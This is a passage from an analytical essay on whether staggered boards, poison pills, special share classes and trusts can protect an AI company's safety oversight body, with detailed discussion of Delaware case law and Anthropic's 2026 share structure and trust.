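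Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov disputed the result in 2017. They found that it lost statistical significance when they left out some very small companies, whose shares trade rarely and can jump for unrelated reasons. Cohen and Wang replied the same year with further tests in which the result held. The result depends heavily on a modest number of companies and a few days of trading. Even if it is right, it measures what investors believed about staggered boards in late 2010, and they may have been wrong.

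Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe instead followed the same companies over time. Suppose one company's Q rises from 0.9 to 1.0 after it adopts a staggered board, while another company never adopts one and its Q stays at 1.5. Comparing the two companies suggests that staggering is harmful, because 1.0 is less than 1.5, but comparing the first company with its own past suggests that it helps. Their summary, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016), reports that adopting a staggered board had a significant positive effect on value in data from 1978 to 2015.

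The 2017 journal version was more cautious. It found no evidence that changes to staggered boards lowered value, and a positive relation only among companies that innovated a lot or relied heavily on long relationships with staff, customers or suppliers. Following companies over time does not fully establish causation either, because directors choose when to propose a staggered board and may do so when they expect the company to do well.

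In 1990, Massachusetts passed a law that took most of that choice away. The British conglomerate BTR had made a hostile bid for the Norton Company, a manufacturer based in the state, and the legislature responded by imposing staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Norton soon agreed to a sale to the French company Saint-Gobain anyway. Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Wang, who had also worked on the Airgas study, found that the law led to a higher Tobin's Q, more investment in research and more patents. The gains were concentrated among innovative companies, particularly those under close scrutiny from Wall Street.

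The Massachusetts study is the most encouraging for an AI company, which also spends heavily on research that outsiders find hard to judge. But it covers only one state at one time, and the benefit it identifies is that managers felt freer to invest for the long term, which is different from a board feeling free to halt a product.

In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They found that neither the negative nor the positive effect was robust, and that the average effect on company value was indistinguishable from zero. Staggering could still affect individual companies, because the average would also be zero if it raised the value of half of them by 3% and lowered the value of the other half by 3%. If the effect does vary by company, it makes little sense to require or oppose staggered boards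 everywhere.

Large investors and the two leading firms that advise them on how to vote have nevertheless mostly opposed staggered boards. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, managers made 88 proposals to introduce them in 1986 but only ten in 2000. Managers lacked a controlling stake in four of those ten cases, and only one of the four proposals passed. Yet among companies selling shares to the public for the first time, the proportion with staggered boards rose from 34% in the early 1990s to 82% at the end of the decade, so buyers of new shares evidently accepted them.

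An AI company that wants a staggered board should therefore write it into the charter before listing its shares, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November 2026 after it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to about $93.5 billion. Investors still bought the shares, though they may have paid less because of the company's governance.

### Anthropic's future staggered board

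Anthropic's board is not staggered yet. A special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Other shareholders cannot outvote them for the seats that the trust does not fill, so staggering would add little protection. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms once most of the co-founders have gone and the special share has lapsed. By contrast, large American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director each year this century.

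Ordinary shareholders will still not elect a majority of the board, because most seats belong to the trust. Suppose the board has seven seats at that point, elected in groups of three, two and two. The trust has four seats, two in the group of three and one in each group of two. Shareholders could win only the other three seats, with or without staggering. Staggering would, however, slow a change of direction by the trust itself. If new trustees wanted to abandon the company's safety rules, they would need all four of their seats, which would take three elections. With the shareholders' help, they would need only two elections.

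This assumes that the trustees have to wait for elections. Under Delaware's default rule, a director on a staggered board can be removed early only for cause, even by the class of shares that elected that director, but a charter can provide otherwise. If Anthropic's trust keeps the power to dismiss its directors at will, staggering will not restrain a captured trust, which could replace all four in a day. If the trust loses that power, trustees who discover that their directors are ignoring a danger might have to wait up to three years to replace the last of them. The prospectus describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove these directors, which would fit either rule.

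Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. How the trustees keep their positions will then matter more than the directors' terms. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the trust agreement became public only in October 2026, as an exhibit to the share filing.

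One-year terms would let shareholders of a normal company replace the whole board every year. Anthropic's trustees also have one-year terms under the 2023 arrangement, but only their fellow trustees decide whether to re-elect them. Three trustees who agree can decline to re-elect the other two within a year, without having to show cause. A trustee who wanted to raise an unwelcome concern would have to consider that. If trustees served five-year terms, with one ending each year, the same majority might have to wait as long as five years to remove both dissenters. But trustees might also have to wait that long to replace a colleague who had stopped paying attention.

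Staggered terms would protect Anthropic's board most if the trust's special stock ceased to exist, which the company's filing provides for. Ordinary shareholders might then be able to fill every seat, and the staggered timetable would be the main obstacle to a new majority of owners taking control of the board.

### Pressures that need no election

A delay of one or two years is long compared with the life of an AI model. Leading companies release several models a year, so if a board can halt a release until the second election, no one may still want to release that model by then. Staggered terms give less protection to a standing rule, such as a limit on what any model may do before release, because the rule has to survive every election and its opponents can start replacing directors before the rule has stopped anything.

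Staggered terms do not slow a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened. They may make such threats more likely, because people who cannot soon win a vote have more reason to look for other ways to put pressure on the board.

Investors and computing suppliers can also withdraw support without waiting for a vote. If the company ran short of cash before its first annual meeting, the directors would still be in office, but they might have to choose between lifting the halt and closing the company.

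Staggered terms help a little with information, although they do not oblige managers to tell the board anything, whether they are set in a bylaw or the charter. At most about a third of the directors are new in any year, so some members always remember earlier tests and assurances. Supporters of staggered boards also argue that executives have less influence over directors with three-year terms than over those who need renomination every year. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a bylaw would secure these benefits without blocking takeovers. However, an oversight board may have to resist its shareholders as well as its managers, which gives it a reason to prefer the charter.

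Directors can also resign whenever they like. Suppose the same board of seven now has four members who support a halt and three who oppose it. If two of the four resign because they are tired, afraid of lawsuits or tempted by another job, the opponents have a majority of three to two. Under Delaware's default rule, the opponents can then fill both vacancies and lift the halt the same day.

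## Poison pills: making a change of control too expensive

Staggered terms determine when shareholders can vote directors out, but a bidder can still buy more votes in the meantime. A poison pill makes those purchases very expensive. The bidder must then persuade the directors to cancel the pill or win enough elections to replace them.

### How the dilution works

A board creates a pill by attaching to every share a right to buy new stock at a discount. Shareholders can use these rights only once one holder's stake reaches a threshold, commonly between 15% and 20% of the company, and that holder is excluded.

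Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder reaches the threshold by acquiring 20 of them. Each of the other 80 shares carries a right to buy two new shares at $5. If their owners use all the rights, they pay $800 for 160 new shares. The company was worth $1,000 and now has another $800 in cash, so its 260 shares are worth $6.92 each. The bidder's votes fall from 20% to 7.7% of the total, and its stake falls from $200 to about $138, a 31% loss.

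The other shareholders gain the $62 that the bidder loses. Any of them who doesn't use the rights loses as much per share as the bidder, so nearly everyone has a reason to use them.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this pill adds $62 to c, the cost of taking authority back from the board. A bidder who expected control to be worth an extra $100 would still go ahead. Many pills are harsher, and if the new shares were almost free, the same bidder would lose 62% of the stake's value. Bidders therefore rarely cross the threshold. One exception came in 2008, when the software company Trilogy deliberately passed a 4.99% limit at its rival Selectica. Selectica's board carried out the threat and cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%.

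Directors can normally cancel the rights for a token payment, so the bidder has to negotiate with them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Redemption Mechanisms in Poison Pills* (2023) distinguishes two designs. With a "trip wire", the directors lose the power to cancel once the bidder crosses the threshold. With a "last look", they keep it for a set period afterwards. A trip wire makes the threat more believable because nobody can then pressure the directors into cancelling, but it also stops them from cancelling if the threshold is crossed by accident.

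Newly elected directors can also cancel a pill, so a pill protects a board much better when directors' terms are staggered. Some companies adopted provisions that, according to *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022), were meant to stop investors from seating directors committed to ending the pill. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down one that barred a new board from cancelling the pill for six months, holding that only a company's charter can take away a board's basic powers.

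### What a board may defend against

The first poison pill to reach the Delaware Supreme Court belonged to Household International, a financial services and transport group. The directors adopted it by fourteen votes to two in August 1984, when no bid was pending (*Moran v. Household Intern., Inc*, 1985). The court upheld the pill in a suit brought by one of the dissenters, whose own company was Household's largest shareholder and had discussed a buyout.

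The court applied a test from a case earlier that year, in which the oil company Unocal had offered to buy back its shares from everyone except a hostile bidder. Directors resisting a bid may be protecting their own jobs, so courts examine their conduct more closely than an ordinary business decision. Moore (1985), in *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co*, held that directors must have reasonable grounds for seeing a danger to the company and must respond reasonably to that danger. They may consider the effect on employees, customers and "perhaps even the community generally". A year later, the same court added that any such concern must be rationally related to some benefit for shareholders, which may limit how far a safety board could rely on it.

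The 2011 Airgas ruling shows how long a board can refuse a takeover bid. Air Products was offering $70 a share in cash, and Airgas's directors thought the company was worth at least $78. They had kept the pill in place for over a year and lost a board election, and most shareholders would probably have accepted the offer. FindLaw's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* reproduces the opinion of the judge, William Chandler, who wrote that he personally thought the pill had served its purpose because shareholders had all the information they needed. But he let it stand because he felt bound by higher-court rulings that treat a low price as a threat, since shareholders might disbelieve the board and sell by mistake. Air Products gave up, and in 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide for $143 a share.

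Chandler relied heavily on how the directors had reached their decision. They were independent and had consulted three outside financial advisers. Even Air Products' nominees agreed with them, and one told the board, "We have to protect the pill." OpenAI's directors in 2023, who acted without a full inquiry, would have struggled to meet that standard.

Ten years later the court rejected a pill aimed at shareholders who might want to influence a company without buying it. The pipeline operator Williams had adopted it in March 2020, after its share price fell by about 55% in under three months. The judge, McCormick (2021), found in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* that the pill had a 5% threshold, while only 2% of pills had a threshold below 10%. A 5% stake would still have cost about $650 million. McCormick objected more strongly to a clause that added together the stakes of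 investors who acted "in parallel", even if they had made no agreement. Attending the same meetings could count as evidence that they had done so. If two investors had each dealt with a third, the clause could combine their stakes even though they did not know of each other.

Williams's directors had no particular investor in mind but feared that one might push for short-term profits or distract managers during the crisis. Most admitted that they had not read the pill's key terms before the lawsuit. McCormick held that a general worry about activism is not a threat that justifies a pill. Directors cannot justify interfering with shareholders' influence by arguing that shareholders would otherwise vote mistakenly.

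These rulings are in some tension. The risk that shareholders would sell by mistake justified a pill in the Airgas case, but the risk that they would vote by mistake did not justify one in the Williams case. A board that has halted an AI model can therefore use a pill against someone buying up votes to reverse the halt, but it has much less freedom to obstruct shareholders who already have enough votes. Thompson's *The New Unocal* describes how, since the start of the 2020s, Delaware's courts have incorporated a stricter standard for interference with voting into the Unocal test.

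### The mission defence in eBay v. Newmark

Unlike those boards, craigslist's claimed to be protecting a public mission. The classified advertising site charged for only a few kinds of listing, and its founder, Craig Newmark, and chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned a little over a quarter of the shares, and the two men owned the rest.

In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States and then refused to sell its craigslist shares. Newmark and Buckmaster spent six months planning their response with lawyers. In January 2008 they adopted a poison pill and a staggered board, and told eBay the next day. The pill would take effect if eBay or either of the two men acquired another 0.01% of the shares, or if anyone else reached 15%, so nobody could buy eBay's whole stake without being diluted.

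The Delaware opinion in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), also by Chandler, records Newmark and Buckmaster's explanation. They feared that after their deaths their heirs would sell to eBay, which would abandon craigslist's public service for profit. Chandler struck down the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot use one to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximising shareholders' wealth. He reasoned that Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen to form a corporation and had accepted eBay as a shareholder, so they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

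He also had narrower reasons. He did not believe that craigslist had a distinctive culture, since giving away a service to attract customers is a common sales tactic. He found that the two men had really wanted to punish eBay for competing. The pill was also badly suited to its stated purpose, because the two men could protect craigslist's approach as long as they held a majority, whether or not eBay sold its shares.

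*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took the ruling as proof that a for-profit company may legally pursue only shareholder wealth. Chandler was less sweeping, writing that courts would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately benefit shareholders. craigslist could keep giving away most of its listings. An ordinary company's board could similarly halt a model and expect a court to defer, but a pill adopted to protect the halt would face the tougher Unocal test.

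### How far public benefit law changes the answer

*AI Governance*, an article by the venture capital fund Variant, describes the public benefit corporation (PBC) as an exception to the rule in the craigslist case. This seems right, at least in legal principle. A PBC's directors must weigh its stated public benefit against profit, so a court could hardly call defending that benefit an improper purpose. The July 2026 ruling that PBC directors need not seek only the best price when they sell control also supports this reading.

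Chandler's other objections would still apply. A PBC's directors would have to show that the threat to the mission was real, that they had investigated it and that the pill would reduce it. A vague mission makes this difficult. Variant recommends naming something a court could check, such as a safety evaluation required before any release. If the charter included that requirement, directors could cite a bidder's promise to drop the evaluation, which is much stronger evidence than craigslist's fears about its owners' heirs.

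How closely a court would examine a PBC's pill is also unsettled, because no Delaware court appears to have decided whether the PBC statute or the Unocal test prevails. The statute protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, but the Unocal test exists because directors resisting a takeover usually have one. Shareholders can also avoid the question by ending the company's PBC status, which Variant notes takes a simple majority vote. A pill makes that majority harder to buy, but it doesn't stop an existing majority from voting to end PBC status.

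### Whether pills deter bidders

Comment and Schwert (1993) asked in *Poison or Placebo* whether pills and state anti-takeover laws had caused the decline in takeovers at the end of the 1980s. By then, 87% of companies listed on American exchanges were covered by at least one of these defences. In a large sample, they found that pills did not deter takeovers, but that shareholders of companies with pills received higher premiums over the market price. The data end in 1991, and the study was published in a journal in 1995.

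This is compatible with the finding by Bebchuk and colleagues that targets with effective staggered boards stayed independent much more often than others. Almost any target could use a pill, so their comparison mainly shows what staggered terms add to one. If a target has only a pill, the bidder needs to win just one election, and many boards use the time to negotiate a better offer. That is a good result for shareholders who want to sell, but a safety board that lifts a halt in return for better terms has failed to hold its decision.

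Studies that compare companies with and without pills are also hard to interpret, because a board can adopt a pill overnight without asking shareholders. A company that has none still has what the legal scholar John Coates called a "shadow pill". Williams, for example, kept a conventional plan on file for use in an emergency. Bidders know that a board can adopt a pill when it needs one, so formally adopting one in advance may change very little.

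Companies with pills nevertheless tend to have lower market values. By one estimate the difference is 5%, or up to 16% in some versions. *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (Catan, 2019) followed almost 2,200 companies from 1996 to 2014 to see whether pills adopted with no bid in sight were the cause. All of the fall in value around adoption came beforehand, and companies were adopting pills because they were already in trouble. Quarterly figures in Catan's 2016 working paper show a sharp drop two to three quarters before adoption, no significant change in the quarter of adoption, and stable values afterwards.

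The way companies gave up their pills supports this reading. The share of large listed companies with a pill of this kind fell from about 60% in 2002 to under 10% in 2014. In December 2004 the leading adviser to institutional investors began recommending votes against directors who adopted or renewed such pills. More than 90% of companies kept theirs until the scheduled expiry date, and over 70% of those then let it lapse. The expiry dates had little to do with company performance, so if pills reduced company value, that value should have risen when the pills expired, but Catan found no such effect.

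The pandemic provided another test, because it struck suddenly, hurt some companies much more than others and came when few had a pill. Ofer Eldar and Michael Wittry found in a 2021 study of this period that companies whose shares had fallen furthest were more likely to adopt one. But according to McCormick, 13 of the 21 companies that adopted pills between 13 March and 6 April 2020 already faced an activist campaign. When a company adopts a pill during a campaign, its share price afterwards partly reflects news about the campaign, so it is weak evidence about the pill itself.

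An oversight body might not have a shadow pill of its own, because only a company's board of directors can adopt a poison pill. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation, and Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who might adopt a pill but can't adopt one themselves.

### Consequences for attacking an oversight body

A company could borrow the principle of the poison pill by setting in advance a consequence for removing or bypassing its oversight body. eBay accepted a contract of this general kind when it bought into craigslist in 2004. It gained a veto over charter changes that would harm it, but agreed to lose the veto if it competed with craigslist in American job advertising and did not stop within ninety days of a warning. The clause did not deter eBay, which launched its site even though an executive involved apparently knew the possible consequences.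 Chandler held eBay to the clause and upheld the staggered board that craigslist then adopted, which eBay could otherwise have vetoed, because eBay had accepted that risk when it signed.

Some loan agreements let lenders demand early repayment if shareholders replace most of the board. In 2013 the energy company SandRidge warned shareholders that electing a rival group of directors could force it to buy back $4.3 billion of debt. SandRidge's directors could prevent this by approving the rival candidates, and the Court of Chancery held that they could not withhold approval just to keep their seats. A safety body that asked for a similar clause would need to show that the clause protected more than its members' jobs. The clause would also have to be in the charter or a contract with an outsider, because new directors could immediately repeal a board policy.

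Compulsory publication already exists in a limited form. American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement with the company or was removed for cause, the company must describe the circumstances and publish any letter the director sends about them. If it removes a director without cause, it only has to announce the departure. These rules cover a company's directors, not the trustees of a body such as Anthropic's trust. A duty to publish an oversight body's reasons for a halt whenever someone removes its members is still only a proposal. The threat of publication would be easy to carry out, so opponents would have to take it seriously, and it could deter managers who need the trust of customers or regulators. It would be less likely to deter staff who already know the reasons and disagree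 with them.

A limited form of notice to a regulator also exists. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Anthropic's trust has a right to advance notice of some company actions, but that notice goes only to the trustees. Notice deters people to the extent that its recipient can act on it. An attorney general who supervises a charity can sue over a change that violates its purpose, but may have no power over the release of a model. An automatic report to a safety regulator each time a company overrides a halt is still only a proposal.

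A freeze on model transfers would be the most severe of these consequences, and no leading AI company appears to have adopted one. A company might agree with its computing suppliers that, if anyone removed the oversight body's members during a halt, nobody could sell, license or copy the model to a new owner for ninety days. This could discourage a buyer who wanted the halted model quickly. It would have had little effect on Microsoft in 2023, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

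A freeze would also be harder to carry out than a pill, because a pill benefits everyone except the bidder. A freeze would cost the company sales and reduce the value of its staff's shares, so people who had no part in the attack would want it lifted. If the body could waive the freeze, they would press its members to do so. If nobody could, a mistaken halt would become more expensive to correct. Either way, a freeze mostly increases what people stand to lose in the dispute, unless the opponents' plan depends on moving the model.

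Terms for employees' shares could work more like a poison pill. A company could promise to divide the unvested shares of anyone who leaves among the people who stay. If 770 employees each held the same number of unvested shares and 700 of them left, the remaining 70 would each have eleven times as many. Their holdings would be worth more than before unless the share price fell by more than 91%, which would give each employee a reason to stay even as others left. No AI company appears to have tried this, and it would fail if a new employer covered the leavers' losses and the staff expected the company to collapse without them.

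## Special shares and trusts: Anthropic's arrangement

A special class of shares can make a company's decisive votes impossible to buy, where a poison pill only makes votes expensive. Anthropic has given one such share to its trust and another to its founders, so people who bought its stock in the November 2026 offering cannot replace any director while the founders are united against them.

### How a share can elect directors and earn nothing

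An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on dividends and on whatever is left if the company closes. A company's charter can separate these rights, so that one class of shares carries dividends but no vote and another carries only a vote.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares and one special share that alone elects four of the seven directors. If the company pays out $1,000, each ordinary share receives $1 and the special share receives nothing. Even if the company issued a million more ordinary shares, the special share alone would still elect those four directors.

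Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the company's Class T stock. Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The merger did not weaken the trust, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class, however many shares it contains.

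The founders' Class F share votes alongside the ordinary shares, but its number of votes adjusts to keep it at 50.1% of the total. If the ordinary shares have N votes and Class F has V, then

V / (V + N) = 0.501, so V ≈ 1.004N

If ordinary shares carried ten billion votes, Class F would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sold another billion voting shares, Class F would gain slightly more than a billion votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the arrangement is modelled on that of Palantir, a data analysis company that also has a founders' share with an adjustable number of votes.

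Giving the trust no economic stake removes a conflict of interest, because a trustee with a large shareholding would lose money by supporting a halt that lowered the share price. Having no stake also means that a trustee loses no money by supporting a halt that turns out to be a mistake.

### Who has which votes

Anthropic's filing of 17 November 2026, the day before it priced the offering, describes five classes:

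| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
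| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote therefore gives them three of the seven seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

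Anthropic's seven co-founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are generally split the same way as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

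As founders leave, fewer people are needed to direct the founders' vote. It takes four when all seven remain but only two when three remain, and those two would control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. They would not need to own much of the company, since Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The four trustees in office are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

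### Public shareholders try to lift a halt

Suppose Anthropic's board has voted four to three to halt a new model, with all four of the trust's directors voting to halt it. Most public shareholders want the model released.

They can try to fill the three seats that the general vote decides. If the founders oppose them, they lose by 50.1% to 49.9% even with every Class A vote. In practice, they would lose by more, because the founders also own Class A shares. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

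A bidder could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on Class A stock and still not elect any directors, so Anthropic does not need a poison pill while the Class F share exists.

The public's chances improve if the founders are divided. Suppose three founders want the model released, three support the halt and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour candidates who would release the model, 60% of the Class F votes go to them too. Those candidates win all three seats, but the trust's four directors still outvote them.

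Public shareholders cannot abolish the trust's seats on their own, because the board must propose any change to the charter and the trust's directors are a majority of the board. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would damage its special rights.

Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation (PBC) need $2 million of stock to sue over the duty to balance, which is only about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price. But a court would rarely overturn a halt ordered by informed directors with no conflict of interest.

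Shareholders who dislike the halt can sell. A falling share price would not change the board's vote, but it might worry the staff, many of whom own stock, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

### The founders try

Suppose the founders want the model released. They can choose all three directors whom the trust does not elect, and two founders already sit on the board, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as chair. If all four of the trust's directors vote against release, the founders still lose by four votes to three.

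The obvious ways around the board's majority seem closed. Adding seats would not help, because the Class T directors must make up a majority of the authorised board. A board of nine, for example, would need at least five. The same directors who ordered the halt would have to propose any change to the charter. Before the offering, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent, according to loops.

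The founders need to win over only one of the trust's four directors. These Class T directors owe the company the same legal duties as any other director and do not have to follow the trustees' wishes. If one of them comes to think the danger is small, the vote becomes four to three for release. The trust can ordinarily replace that director, but the model may already be on sale by then.

An empty trust seat could help the founders even more. The trust's fourth board seat, vacant since May, was still empty at the end of October. The directors in its other three seats were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Christopher Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. If the board's other three directors had voted against them, the vote would have been tied, and Dario Amodei could have used the chief executive's tie-breaking vote to lift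 a halt without changing any rule, unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that provision, the trust has a majority only while its fourth seat is filled.

The founders also manage the company, so they can influence what the board learns. The board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but it cannot remove him as a director, and the founders can re-elect him. If the board dismissed him, he could therefore still oppose its decisions as a director, while staff decided whether to leave the company with him.

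The founders would not necessarily want to lift a halt. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that, in their letter to investors, they reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Their example is a model that they first kept from wide release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Class F protects whichever decision the founders prefer, so if they support a halt, it protects the halt against every other shareholder.

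### The founders and the staff together

The arrangement's most unusual rule covers the "designated" director, who holds one of the trust's four seats. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

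Other accounts support the outline of this rule. Zinner found in the final prospectus that one of the trust's seats carries an extra approval requirement. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Anthropic's filing confirms that Class E votes only on certain matters. The evidence for the committee's part in the process comes mainly from the TechCrunch report.

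Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Whether they could do so during a halt depends on what the designated director does.

If the designated director sides with the founders, Mowshowitz is right. The designated director and the three directors elected by the general vote form a majority of four and vote to release the model. The trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, but the nominating committee refuses, the employees vote to keep the director, and the trust has no more votes. The new majority might even be able to choose the members of the nominating committee, since boards usually appoint their own committees.

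If the designated director supports the halt, the founders and staff will find it harder to overturn. The reported rule lets employees overrule the trust's choice, but does not let the founders remove a director whom the trust wants to keep. The halt therefore lasts at least until that director's term ends, which would take a year at most because Anthropic's directors do not yet serve staggered terms. If the rule also covers reappointments, the committee could then refuse to approve the director and the employees could reject them.

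Rejecting the trust's choice would not give the founders the seat. The trust could propose someone else, and the board could be tied three to three while the seat stayed empty. If the chief executive could break the tie, the founders would win. If he could not, a halt would survive the tie if the original decision kept it in force until a majority lifted it, but not if the decision made it expire unless the board renewed it.

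So the founders and staff cannot simply order the release of a model that all four of the trust's directors want to halt. But if the committee and the staff oppose the trust, it can fill only three of the seven seats as it likes, one short of a majority. A trust that wants to impose a halt on a reluctant board could therefore replace its other three directors with people who favour a halt and still need the designated director's vote.

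Employees get a vote only if the nominating committee objects to the trust's choices, so it matters a great deal who sits on the committee. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to oversee nominations. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group has most of the votes for directors, and Anthropic states in its filing that it qualifies. Nasdaq would therefore allow founders to sit on the committee, though the charter or bylaws may not. A committee made up of the trust's own directors would probably approve the trust's choices, leaving employees without a vote.

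The employees might also support the trust. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and a vote would let them confirm the trust's candidate after the committee objected. A secret ballot on a single director would put them under less pressure than the open letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023.

Still, staff who own stock have a financial reason to oppose a long halt, and Pagano and Volpin's work suggests that they will often side with managers. 凤凰网 compares the arrangement with the revolt at OpenAI and concludes that Anthropic seems to have built this kind of employee power into its structure. The formal vote covers one seat and takes effect only if the committee refuses to approve the trust's decision. A vote on Class E shares does not stop employees from threatening to resign at any time, over any decision.

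### Partners without votes

Class N stock gives its holders a financial stake but no vote on general matters, the opposite of Class T. This restriction applies to Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and the accompanying private sale, before slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but Class A as a whole cannot exceed 49.9% while the founders' share exists.

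The private sale raised $26 billion from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. According to Zinner, five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner adds that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

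Google can have influence without a vote. Before the offering, it had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions. It then bought about $10 billion of stock, which counted towards that sum and left $10 billion of conditional financing. A director worried about how Google would react to a halt would think about the remaining $10 billion and the supply of computing capacity.

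The offering did make Anthropic less vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments would fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. The new money would cover those payments and leave about $46 billion, before counting revenue from models already on sale. That could pay for a halt of several months, but it is small beside total commitments of roughly $900 billion, which Anthropic can hardly meet without new products.

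### What the trust cannot do

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and Popular AI reports that the October prospectus explicitly rules it out. Trustees can choose directors and offer advice, but they cannot set a safety threshold, refuse a release or order engineers to stop training a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is true in that the directors it elects can block them.

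Acting through directors takes time. The trustees must learn of a danger, agree that it is serious and persuade the directors, or replace them with people who understand the issue. Under the charter that loops examined, the trust had a right to advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. That would help if the company were about to sell a dangerous model, but not with an ordinary product launch, which the trustees can do little about if they learn of it only on the day.

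Managers may not have to take a release to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. The directors can always demand a say, but if they do not, the managers' decision stands.

The trust is harder to examine than the company. The trust agreement is now public, but in early October 2026 loops drew attention to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published and to which the trust was apparently a party. Loops thought it might oblige the trust to choose its directors in a particular way. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company lists its shares. If this one stayed in force after a listing, its terms could matter as much as the number of seats.

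The trust also does not have to make public filings of its own, according to loops. If the board ignored the trustees' advice to halt a model, the trustees could reappoint the same directors without anyone outside learning of it. Investors and regulators can see who the directors are, but that is little evidence of whether the trust is acting as a check on the company.

### What studies of unequal votes found

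Researchers have studied dual-class shares mainly as a way for founders and their families to keep control after selling most of a company. The concern is that people with most of the votes but little of the stock can make decisions whose costs fall mostly on others. Anthropic's founders are an extreme case because they own so little of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own about a tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% and describes it as one of the smallest of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

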